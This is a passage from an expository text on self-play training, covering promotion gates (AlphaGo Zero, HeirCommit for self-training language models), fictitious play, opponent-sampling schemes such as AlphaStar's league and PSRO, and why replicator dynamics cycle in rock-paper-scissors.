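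Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, agrees it is surprising that the method works at all but rejects the claim that it reached a level similar to that of his 1992 networks. Nobody had tested those networks against Pubeval, so he had two of them play it 10,000 games each. The one with 20 hidden units, which had almost the same design as Pollack and Blair's, won nearly 56%, and one with 40 hidden units won 60%. He calculated that the gap between 56% and the 40–45% won by Pollack and Blair's network equals 400 to 550 rating points in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

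Tesauro suspected that the mutation method had learned only a linear scoring rule, in which each feature of the board adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others. Pubeval is linear, so a network that can combine features should be able to beat it. When he repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, his best network won 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving, and a network with weights that small behaves almost linearly.

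Tesauro's figures undercut the claim that the learning rule was secondary. Two networks of nearly the same design, both trained by self-play on the same game, differed greatly in strength. Pollack and Blair can still claim, more modestly, that self-play in a game like backgammon can take even a very crude learner from nothing to a respectable level. The crude learner gets one yes-or-no answer per match for all of its almost 4,000 weights, whereas TD learning gets a correction at every position.

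### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind combined a much richer learning signal with a much larger promotion test. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned Go without any human games. For each position, its single network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win.

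Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated lines of play using Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move its network rated most probable. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The bonus first steers the search towards moves with a high P, then shrinks as N grows, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

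After the search, the program plays each move with a probability that depends on how often the simulations chose it. Moves chosen this way are usually much stronger than those the network picks alone. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so with a gap of 2,130 the network alone would almost never win.

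The network then learns to imitate the search. For each position, the program stores the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p and its predicted result v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term in the loss penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

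This way of learning avoids the slow start of a rare strategy under softmax policy gradient. Here the push on a move's logit is the search probability minus the network's probability. If the network gives a move 1% and the search gives it 60%, the push is 0.59. Under softmax policy gradient with rewards between 0 and 1, the average push on the same move could not exceed 0.01. But the search still has to find the move, and because the bonus is proportional to P, it explores moves with a near-zero network probability very little.

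Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, without the cycling or forgetting that earlier work had led researchers to expect. After 4.9 million games over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

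### The arithmetic of the 55% gate

AlphaGo Zero added a test to this loop. A new network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network.

A challenger that is exactly as good as the champion wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. To pass, it must win about two standard deviations more than that, which happens about 2% of the time. A challenger that truly wins 52% of games averages 208 wins and passes about 11% of the time. One that truly wins 55% averages 220, just below the passing score, and passes about 48% of the time. The table compares this gate with the earlier ones, assuming that games are independent and never drawn. Games played with Pollack and Blair's paired dice are not independent, so the figures for their rules are rough.

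| Rule for promotion | True win rate 45% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win one game (Samuel's first rule) | 45% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Win 3 of 4 (Pollack and Blair) | 24% | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| Win 5 of 6 (Pollack and Blair) | 6.9% | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Win 7 of 8 (Pollack and Blair) | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Win more than 220 of 400 (AlphaGo Zero) | under 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 48% |

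A stricter rule over a handful of games rejects almost every challenger. Requiring seven wins out of eight games rejects nearly all challengers of equal strength, but also 94% of those with a true win rate of 55%. Telling the two apart requires more games.

Even 400 games are too few to detect small improvements. A gate needs about 7,000 games to promote 90% of challengers with a true win rate of 52% while promoting only 2% of those equal to the current player. If the true win rate is 55%, about 1,100 games are enough.

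AlphaGo Zero kept training its network in parallel with self-play, so a network that failed the test could keep its gains, improve further and try again. A 52% win rate is worth about 14 Elo points. If three such gains add up, the challenger wins about 56% of games against the old champion and passes the test about 64% of the time. In the meantime, the older network keeps generating the training games. Repeated testing also makes a false promotion more likely. If 34 challengers in a row are exactly as good as the champion, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

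### Why AlphaZero could do without a gate

AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, had no such gate, as Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note in *Selection Is Not Learning*. It kept a single network, updated it continually and used the latest version to generate games. It beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, so a gate is not necessary for strong play. The match does not isolate the effect of removing the gate, because the two programs differed in other ways.

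The case for dropping a gate is stronger when few updates do harm. When a search reliably finds better moves than the network, imitating it should usually improve the network slightly, and a 55% gate tends to block such small gains. Without a gate, the latest network can also start producing games at once. The saving in computing is smaller. If a program like AlphaGo Zero tested its network after every 1,000 of its 700,000 updates, the tests would take 280,000 games, about 6% of the number it played for training.

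Developers who mainly fear a sudden collapse can set the bar below 50%. If a challenger needs only 180 wins out of 400, one equal to the champion passes about 98% of the time, and one whose true win rate is 40% passes about 2% of the time. Small gains then get through almost without delay, but so do small losses, which could add up over many generations. Like plain self-play, a gate that tests only against the current champion relies on transitivity.

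### When most updates do harm

The same choice arises for language models that train on tasks they write themselves, but they have no search that reliably produces better answers. Yang and colleagues studied three such systems, R-Zero, Agent0 and Skill Self-Play. In R-Zero, for example, one model writes problems for another to solve. All three choose tasks that seem to be the right difficulty and then keep every update from training on them.

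Yang and colleagues tested whether these updates helped by examining 96 of them from Skill Self-Play, all on tasks with verified answers. After each update, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers on held-out questions. Of the 96 updates, 60 did not raise this probability. The measure is more sensitive than accuracy because a model can become slightly less confident in a correct answer and still give it.

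They also show that choosing tasks more carefully cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose two models behave identically before training and receive the same valid task, but the update improves one by Δ and makes the other worse by Δ. A rule that uses only behavior before the update cannot distinguish them, so it must accept the update with the same probability p in both cases. On average, its result falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)Δ in the first case and pΔ in the second, and at least one of these is Δ/2 or more. This is a worst case, and it excludes rules that use the gradients, but it is a reason to test the updated model directly.

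Yang and colleagues call their gate HeirCommit. It freezes the updated model, tests it and the current model on the same fresh questions, and keeps the update only if the updated model does better. They applied it to 64 updates from each system and used a separate set of questions to judge which updates were harmful.

| System | Harmful share, all updates | Harmful share, accepted updates | Updates accepted | Useful updates kept |
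|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Self-Play | 58% | 16% | 25 of 64 | 21 of 27 |
| R-Zero | 77% | 13% | 15 of 64 | 13 of 15 |
| Agent0 | 47% | 15% | 33 of 64 | 28 of 34 |

Across the three systems, the gate stopped 105 of 116 harmful updates and 14 of 76 useful ones. For R-Zero and Skill Self-Play, it turned an average loss per update into an average gain. Agent0's updates already helped slightly on average, and with the gate it gained about five times as much per update. The gate missed only four, two and five harmful updates in the three systems, so the differences between their error rates could easily be due to chance.

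### Why the winner needs a second test

HeirCommit uses fresh questions because the score used to select a model tends to overstate how good that model is. Suppose ten challengers, all exactly as good as the champion, each play it 400 times. Their true win rate is 50%, but the top scorer will average about 54% because it is the luckiest of the ten. There is also about an 18% chance that at least one passes the 55% gate, compared with 2% for a single challenger. If the top scorer plays another 400 games, its expected score is 50% and its chance of a false pass is 2%.

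Yang and colleagues prove the general result that if each candidate's score equals its true value plus an error that averages zero, the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value. A fresh test of the winner removes this bias because the winner is chosen before the test begins, but the new score still has ordinary sampling error.

Yang and colleagues found the same bias in the choice of training tasks. R-Zero and Agent0 sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as the target. When Yang and colleagues sampled new answers, the share that agreed with the target fell by 8.6 percentage points in Agent0 and 4.1 in R-Zero. The share hardly changed for targets chosen independently of the sampled answers. About half of Agent0's chosen tasks and 42% of R-Zero's also fell outside the intended difficulty range on the second sample.

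To test the gate over many generations, Yang and colleagues built it into a larger system, EvoHeir. In each round, EvoHeir trains two separate copies of the current model and uses 16 questions to choose among the two copies and the unchanged model. After further training, it compares the result with the current model on 32 fresh questions. With the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, the full system averaged 31.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks after ten rounds. Removing the 32-question comparison reduced the average to 29.8%, the largest drop from removing any single component. That was no better than Agent0's 30.0%, even with the rest of the system in place.

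A test on 32 questions is still noisy, and EvoHeir accepts any improvement above zero. Yang and colleagues give a formula for a safer threshold. With 32 questions, keeping the chance of accepting a harmful update below 5% would require an improvement of about 43 percentage points in a single round. Accepting a one-point improvement with the same guarantee would take about 60,000 questions. The formula is cautious and real error rates may be much lower, but the reported runs have no such guarantee.

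Another weakness is that EvoHeir marks its test questions against the current model's own most common answer. It uses only questions where at least 70% of that model's valid answers agree, but if the current model is consistently wrong about a question, a new model that gets it right will lose credit.

### Keeping what a rejected model learned

A gate based only on the overall result discards a model's successes along with its failures. Suppose an update lets a model solve 30 new problems but makes it fail 40 that it could solve before. The gate should reject the updated model, but its 30 new solutions are still correct and could help train a better one.

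EvoHeir stores worked solutions in an archive whether or not it keeps the model that produced them. Before the final test in each round, the chosen model attempts some of the archived problems. If it fails one, a frozen copy of it receives the stored solution as a guide, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without seeing the solution. If it succeeds, training keeps its behavior close to what it was, to prevent forgetting.

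Yang and colleagues tested solutions from ten models weaker than the current one, and in eight cases the solutions still improved the model that learned from them. They also compared archives while holding the number of solutions at 64. Solutions from the current round alone raised accuracy by 0.39 percentage points. Adding solutions from earlier accepted rounds raised the gain to 0.73 points, and also including rejected rounds raised it to 1.39. These are averages over four models with 1,024 questions each, so the difference between the smallest and largest gain is only about ten questions per model.

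A second experiment used twelve models and replaced solutions from accepted sources with the same number of solutions of the same age from rejected sources. The rejected sources gave an additional gain of 0.34 to 0.73 points. Yang and colleagues do not establish why. An accepted model may have already passed on through its weights much of what it learned, so its solutions add less.

The training method also affects how much the model gains and loses by learning from the archive. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 64 solutions added 2.08 points of new successes but lost 2.61 points of old ones. EvoHeir's method added 2.54 points and lost 1.15. In one round, the model incorrectly gave x = 0 as the solution to √(x + 9) = √x + 1. The archive held a correct solution, x = 16, from a model that the gate had rejected one round earlier. After training on the archive, the model could solve the equation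 without help. However, the trained model scored slightly worse than the current model on the fresh questions, and the gate rejected it too.

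## Choosing opponents from earlier generations

A promotion gate compares a new model only with the current one, so it can pass a long series of models that each beat the last without any overall improvement. The usual remedy is to train against older versions as well. Developers must then decide which versions to store, how often to play each one and how much computing to use for these games.

### Why the latest opponent is not enough

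Suppose each generation of a rock-paper-scissors player trains until it finds the best reply to the previous generation. If the first policy always plays Rock, the second always plays Paper, the third Scissors and the fourth Rock again. Every new policy wins every game against its predecessor and would pass any gate. But each one has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value, and the fourth policy is identical to the first. Smaller updates alone do not solve this, since a policy that follows the replicator equation also circles the even mix without getting any closer to it.

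The third policy, Scissors, loses every game to Rock, which the second policy could beat. Training does not penalize this loss because Rock is no longer among the opponents.

### Fictitious play

In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Brown (1949) described several procedures that solve a game by repeated adjustment. In one of them, which became known as fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to the overall mix, as if the opponent drew every move at random from that mix.

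Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the moves of two such players in rock-paper-scissors when both break ties in favor of Rock, then Paper. The two always make the same move. In the table, a move's total is what it would have earned against all the opponent's moves so far.

| Rounds | Move | Rock, Paper, Scissors played so far | Totals for Rock, Paper, Scissors |
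|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, +1, +2 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | +2, −4, +2 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | +2, +3, −5 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | −7, +3, +4 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | +4, −8, +4 |

After both players open with Rock, Paper has the highest total, so they switch to it. Each Paper they play adds a point to the total for Scissors. Scissors ties with Paper after round 3, but the tie goes to Paper, so Scissors only moves ahead after round 4. The players then stay with Scissors until Rock has caught up.

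The moves still cycle forever, and a player who knew the current move could always beat it. But each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so each new run makes up a smaller share of the history. The sixth run covers 11 of the first 36 rounds, and the thirtieth covers 59 of the first 900. The average of all past play therefore settles. After 900 rounds it is 31.1% Rock, 33.3% Paper and 35.6% Scissors, with an exploitability of 0.022, compared with 0.222 after nine rounds.

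The average of the policies from training is worth keeping, because the last checkpoint alone may always play Scissors. To use it, a developer can store the old policies and pick one at random before each game, or train a separate network to imitate the mixture.

### Why the average converges

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. She calculated how much more the two players together could have gained over all rounds so far if each had used the single best reply to the other's whole history, and showed that this amount, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero.

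The proof works up from small games to large ones. Suppose a long stretch of play lasts t rounds, and let a be the largest payoff in the game. If every move of both players was a best reply at some point in the stretch, the totals end close together, because no total can change by more than a in one round. The gap is then at most 4at, however many rounds came before the stretch. If some move was never a best reply, play during the stretch was equivalent to play in a smaller game without that move. The theorem already holds for the smaller game, so the gap grew only slowly during the stretch. In both cases the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

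The average strategy converges to the set of equilibria, but in a game with many equilibria it may move among them indefinitely. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives conditions under which no tie-breaking rule can prevent this.

### The games in which fictitious play converges

Convergence is less reliable outside zero-sum games. It still holds in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to switch strategies. These include games in which all players receive the same payoff. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence there is exponentially slow in the worst case.

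Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves per player where fictitious play never converges. It resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and both get nothing if they tie. Play cycles as before, but the runs grow in proportion to the whole history, so each new run pulls the average away from equilibrium as strongly as the last.

The order of play can also matter. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas nearly all later work has them update simultaneously. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places and start at different ones. If both reply to the other's last position at once, they swap places and miss each other again. If they take turns, the first to move joins the other. Berger uses this turn-taking to give a short proof that Brown's version converges in a wide class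 of potential games, as long as no player is ever indifferent between two moves. When he wrote, nobody had proved the same for simultaneous updates.

### How slow it can be

In the example above, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in all zero-sum games. Wang disproved this with a ten-move game in which exploitability shrinks as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended the result in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructing a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves and exploitability of order t^(−1/k) for every whole number k from 2 upwards. Halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds in the game with 20 moves and 256 times as many in the game with 76.

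These games were designed to make fictitious play slow, and Abernethy and colleagues leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. Small details can also make fictitious play faster. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that it converges much faster in rock-paper-scissors and its larger relatives with equal payoffs if the players settle ties in favor of the next move in the cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule limits runs of the same move to three rounds. The exploitability of the average strategy after t rounds is then exactly 1/t, so after 900 rounds it is about 0.001 instead of 0.022.

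A neural network cannot count moves for every position in Go or StarCraft, so practical systems save checkpoints and draw opponents from them. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes this as a sampled version of fictitious play. These systems also replace the exact best reply with a limited amount of reinforcement learning, so Robinson's guarantee does not apply to them.

### The latest version only

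Playing against the latest version is the cheapest choice, because the program stores nothing extra. AlphaZero needed no older opponents to beat AlphaGo Zero.

A model trained only against its current opponent loses any skill that opponent does not test. A developer can check for this by occasionally saving a checkpoint and playing the current model against the saved ones. With ten checkpoints and 400 games against each, one check takes 4,000 games. If the model beats its recent predecessors but its win rate against an older one is falling, the developer should bring old versions back as training opponents.

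Training against the latest opponent can also fail without any cycle. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which two simulated four-legged "ants" start face to face and each tries to reach a goal behind the other. The winner gets +1,000 and the loser −1,000. When each ant trained against the latest version of the other, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. An agent that loses every game gets the same −1,000 whatever it does, so it can't learn from its score which actions were better.

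### A window of history

Bansal and colleagues fixed the imbalance between the agents by drawing a random old version of the opponent for each game. The weaker agent could then win sometimes, training became more stable, and the policies became more robust.

A developer can also limit how old the opponents are. *CompetEvo* (2024), which evolves the agents' bodies along with their behavior, sets this limit with a threshold δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and 1,000 saved versions, the program is equally likely to pick any of the newest 500. With δ = 0 it picks from the whole history, and with δ close to 1 it picks almost entirely from the latest versions.

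With δ = 0.5, version 100 drops out of the window once training has passed version 200. The model then no longer plays against it and may lose the ability to counter its style of play. Robinson's theorem does not cover this case either, because it concerns averages over the full history.

Wasted games are a bigger problem than storage. A thousand copies of a network with 20 million parameters take up only about 80 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. But if the learner already beats 900 of its 1,000 old versions almost every time, sampling equally from the full history means that 90% of its games are against opponents it can learn little from.

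Equal sampling also hides rare weaknesses. If the learner always beats 999 old versions but always loses to the remaining one, its overall win rate is 99.9%, and only one game in a thousand gives it a chance to learn what it is doing wrong. A very high average win rate with a very low one against a particular version suggests that the program should choose its opponents more selectively.

### The hall of fame

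Researchers who evolve game players had encountered the same problem earlier. In 1997, Rosin and Belew introduced three remedies for use in competitive co-evolution, where populations evolve against each other, and tested them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

A hall of fame saves good individuals from each generation, and new candidates play against some of them as well as against current opponents. This resembles sampling opponents from past generations, but it keeps only the winners, so fewer games go to weak opponents. It can still lose a style of play that never produced a winner, even if that style would beat the current champion.

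Competitive fitness sharing gives more credit for beating opponents that few candidates can beat. Each opponent is worth one point, divided equally among the candidates that beat it. Suppose one of ten candidates beats two opponents, each of which is beaten by nine candidates in total. It earns 2/9 of a point. Another candidate beats only one opponent, which no other candidate can beat, and earns a full point. Simply counting wins would favor the first candidate and might eliminate the second, even though it has a skill the others lack.

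Sharing requires playing every candidate against every opponent, which means 1,000 pairings per generation for ten candidates and 100 opponents. The third remedy, shared sampling, reduces the number of pairings by selecting a small set of strong and varied opponents. All three remedies suit programs that choose among many whole models. When a single network is trained with gradient updates, there are no rival candidates to share points, so developers instead change how often each old opponent appears.

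### OpenAI Five's fixed mix

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Most games were therefore evenly matched, and the rest guarded against forgetting. Playing past versions added little overhead relative to the whole project, which used a total of 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 CPU cores, according to Han and colleagues.

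Playing 80% of games against the latest policy and 20% against older versions would not stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors if each generation learned an exact best reply. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the latest policy always plays Rock. Paper then averages at least 0.6 per game whatever the older versions play, and no other move averages more than 0.2. The next policy will therefore always play Paper, just as it would with no older opponents.

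Old opponents are more useful in a game like Dota than in simultaneous rock-paper-scissors because the network can react to what the other side is doing. It can keep its answer to an old strategy while using a different one against a new strategy, so a few games against old versions may be enough. In rock-paper-scissors, the network can't see the other side's move before choosing its own, so learning one answer comes at the expense of another. An operator should consider alternatives to a fixed mix of opponents if the model keeps losing to some old versions even though it plays them regularly, or if an outside player finds a winning strategy that no past version used.

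### AlphaStar's weighting

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. It trained against opponents drawn from a league, which is a stored population of current and past policies. An opponent that the learner beats with probability w has a weight of (1 − w)² in the draw.

If the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the opponents' weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. Each opponent's share of the games is its weight divided by this total. The table compares these shares with those under other rules.

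| Weight | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − w | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| (1 − w)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| w(1 − w) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Squaring assigns most of the games to the opponents that beat the learner most often. This suits a strong learner, but a weak one may lose nearly every game and, like the ant that fell behind, get too little information to improve. The rule in the last row suits a weak learner better because it favors evenly matched opponents.

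Under the squared rule, an opponent that the learner always beats has a weight of zero. The program then never plays it, so the learner's recorded win rate against it stays at 100% even if the learner can no longer beat it. The program must therefore play some games against old opponents regardless of their weight. It must also keep a win rate for every opponent and update it as the learner changes.

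Weighting by difficulty does not prevent cycles either. Suppose the store holds Rock, Paper and Scissors, the learner always plays Rock, and a draw counts as half a win. Paper gets 80% of the games, Rock 20% and Scissors none, so the best reply is Scissors. Once the learner switches to Scissors, the weights shift towards Rock and the best reply becomes Paper, then Rock again. The learner cycles in the opposite direction from before. In a real run, the equivalent symptom is that the hardest opponent keeps changing among the same few.

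### Exploiters

A learner's stored past versions use only strategies it has already tried. If it has played only Rock and Paper, training against them will never prepare it for Scissors. AlphaStar's training therefore included extra agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in other agents. An exploiter only had to play well against its targets, and its checkpoints were added to the league so that the main agents would train against them.

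Han and colleagues describe the full league as training 12 agents at once. Each of the three StarCraft races had a main agent, a main exploiter that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and two league exploiters that looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The nine exploiters existed to improve the three main agents. The project ran for 44 days on 3,072 of Google's TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores, with 192,000 matches in progress at a time.

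Han and colleagues at Tencent tested whether a league would work with less computing power. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and it generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. The agents kept improving, but their strategies became very narrow. In several repeat runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league produced only a few types of unit.

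Han and colleagues suspected that the agents had explored too little. Exploiters in this league started from a network trained to imitate human games, and with little time to explore, they were likely to find only strategies close to that starting point. The researchers therefore divided the human games by the units or strategies used, trained a separate imitator on each part, and started new exploiters from these specialists. Other new exploiters continued from old ones that still had weaknesses, so the program could develop a promising attack further without having to rediscover it.

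The resulting agent, TStarBot-X, beat two Master and two Grandmaster players by a combined 35 games to 1 after 57 days of training on 144 GPUs. It played only one race on one map, and the researchers had also added rules about the game and a penalty that kept each agent close to its earlier version. The human matches therefore cannot show how much the more varied league contributed. The failed copy is more useful to an operator because it suggests that adding exploiters is unlikely to help if they all attack in the same way, but that starting them from different strategies may.

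### Population-based training

Population-based training also runs many agents at once, but from time to time it replaces a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changes the copy's settings. These settings differ between agents and can include the learning rate or the weight given to different rewards. DeepMind used this method to train agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena.

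Replacing less successful agents with copies of more successful ones selects between whole models more fully than a promotion gate does, because several lineages compete and the successful ones multiply. Developers don't have to tune the settings by hand, but they must train the entire population. Variety can disappear quickly, since each replacement removes one lineage and duplicates another. If most of the population descends from one agent, the operator can copy less often or protect some lineages from replacement.

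### Solving for the right mixture

The schemes so far use a fixed rule to decide how often each old opponent appears, whereas the double oracle algorithm calculates these frequencies by finding an equilibrium. It starts with a small set of strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. Each player then adds the best reply, out of all possible strategies, to the other's equilibrium mixture, and the algorithm solves the enlarged game. It repeats these steps until neither player can find a reply that does better than their current mixture.

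In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm might start with only Rock, to which the best reply is Paper. Once Paper is added, the equilibrium is to play Paper every time, and the best reply is Scissors. Training against the latest version would produce the same sequence up to this point. But once Scissors is added, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No reply beats this mix, so the algorithm stops after two additions at the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches.

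In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted this idea to neural networks as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each strategy is a whole policy, and the first one moves at random. Each round adds a policy trained against the current mixture. The program then computes the next mixture from a payoff table of average results between the stored policies.

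Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in how they weight the stored policies. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives best reply to the latest version, equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from an equilibrium of the payoff table give double oracle.

An equilibrium mixture can give some policies no weight. New policies then get no practice against those opponents and may play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy a minimum share of γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies and the developer sets γ. With ten policies and γ = 0.1, each appears in at least 1% of games. One of their methods for computing the mixture adds this minimum to the replicator equation.

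### What PSRO costs

Like double oracle, PSRO may have to add every strategy in the game before it finishes, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Go has far too many strategies for that. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria of many games need relatively few strategies, in which case a modest set could be enough.

Building the payoff table also takes a lot of computation. A symmetric two-player game with 100 policies has 4,950 pairs, which require nearly two million games at 400 games per pair. Each further policy adds about 40,000 games. For n players with K policies each, the table has K^n entries, so four players with 50 policies each have more than six million combinations. Solving the table is quick for two-player zero-sum games, but no fast general method is known for other games.

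Training often takes the most computation, because each new policy may start from scratch and relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues propose a parallel version that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy learns against recent copies of those below it in a hierarchy, and the program estimates the mixtures during training, without a full payoff table. The copies are slightly out of date, so the result only approximates PSRO.

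PSRO is worth the extra work mainly when the hardest opponent keeps rotating among the same few, because no single policy can then beat them all and the operator needs a mixture. It is a poor choice if each new policy beats every earlier one, because the equilibrium then puts all its weight on the newest policy, and a few test matches against old checkpoints would show as much as the payoff table.

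Later research still uses most of these options. Zhang and colleagues sort current self-play methods into four families: traditional self-play against the latest or earlier versions, PSRO and its descendants, methods that keep training the whole population, and methods that minimize regret. PSRO normally freezes a policy once it joins the population, so an undertrained early policy stays weak. Methods in the third family create all the policies at the start and train each one repeatedly. This lets early members improve, but it also changes the opponents that other members have learned to beat, so their recorded results go out of date.

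## Damping cycles and keeping several strategies alive

Training against old versions slows a cycle but leaves its cause, the learning rule, unchanged. Developers can change the rule so that the policy settles on a mixture of strategies instead of adapting to beat the latest winner. They can also train a population and reward its members for differing from one another. Changing the rule requires only one network and has produced the strongest recent results in games with hidden information.

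### Why the replicator equation goes in circles

Let R, P and S be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. A policy scores zero on average against its own copy, so under the replicator equation each share's growth rate equals that move's score, which is S − P for Rock, R − S for Paper and P − R for Scissors.

These three rates add up to zero, so the product R × P × S never changes. The product is largest at the even mix, where it is 1/27, and falls to zero as any move disappears. A policy that starts at 0.40/0.35/0.25 has a product of 0.035, so it circles the equilibrium along the closed curve of policies with that product, without spiraling in or out. Near the center, one lap takes 2π√3 time units, or about 11.

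The same thing happens in larger two-player zero-sum games if the equilibrium uses every move. Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, trace this to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Under the replicator equation, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policies stays constant, and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extend this result to games with many moves and hidden information, such as poker.

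The average policy over time approaches the equilibrium, as in fictitious play. But Perolat and colleagues point out that deep neural networks are hard to average, so a developer would rather have the current policy converge.

### Why real updates spiral outward

The replicator equation assumes infinitely small steps, but the multiplying rule from the first worked example takes finite ones. It multiplies each share by one plus its score. The three multipliers are positive and average 1, so their product is less than 1 unless they are all equal. R × P × S therefore falls with every update, and the policy moves away from the even mix.

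The first update lowers the product only from 0.0350 to 0.0344. But after 17 updates, the policy is 0.4% Rock, 94% Paper and 5% Scissors, and its exploitability has risen from 0.15 to 0.94.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not prevent it. If the rule multiplies each score by a step size α before adding 1, the distance from the center grows by about 20% per lap with α = 0.1 and by about 2% with α = 0.01.

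Researchers have found similar behavior in multiplicative weights, the family of rules that includes Hedge. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes play as inevitably moving towards the boundary, where some moves are almost never played, even when the equilibrium uses every move. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when players learn from random samples, their play concentrates around fixed choices in games such as rock-paper-scissors. According to *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019), multiplicative weights is also chaotic with a constant step size, so a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different path.

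### Adding an entropy bonus

A simple form of regularization gives rare moves a bonus. If a move has score f and share x, the learner uses f − η ln x instead of f, where η sets the strength of the bonus. With η = 0.1, a move with a share of one third gets a bonus of 0.11, and a move with a share of 1% gets 0.46. This favors high-entropy policies, which spread their probability more evenly across moves.

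Near the even mix, the bonus shrinks the policy's distance from that mix at rate η, while the game keeps the policy circling it. With η = 0.1, the distance halves about every 7 time units (ln 2/0.1). A lap still takes about 11 time units, so the policy spirals inward. After each lap, the distance is about a third of what it was before.

With finite steps, this inward pull competes with the outward spiral. Near the even mix, the policy converges only if

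α < 2η/(1/3 + η²).

A weaker bonus requires smaller steps. For η = 0.1 the limit is a step size of about 0.58, so the original example, with steps of size 1, would still spiral outward. For η = 0.01 the limit is about 0.06.

### The cost of the bonus

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the bonus does no harm, because it pulls the policy towards the even mix, which is also the equilibrium. In most games the even mix is not an equilibrium, so the bonus pulls the policy away from equilibrium play.

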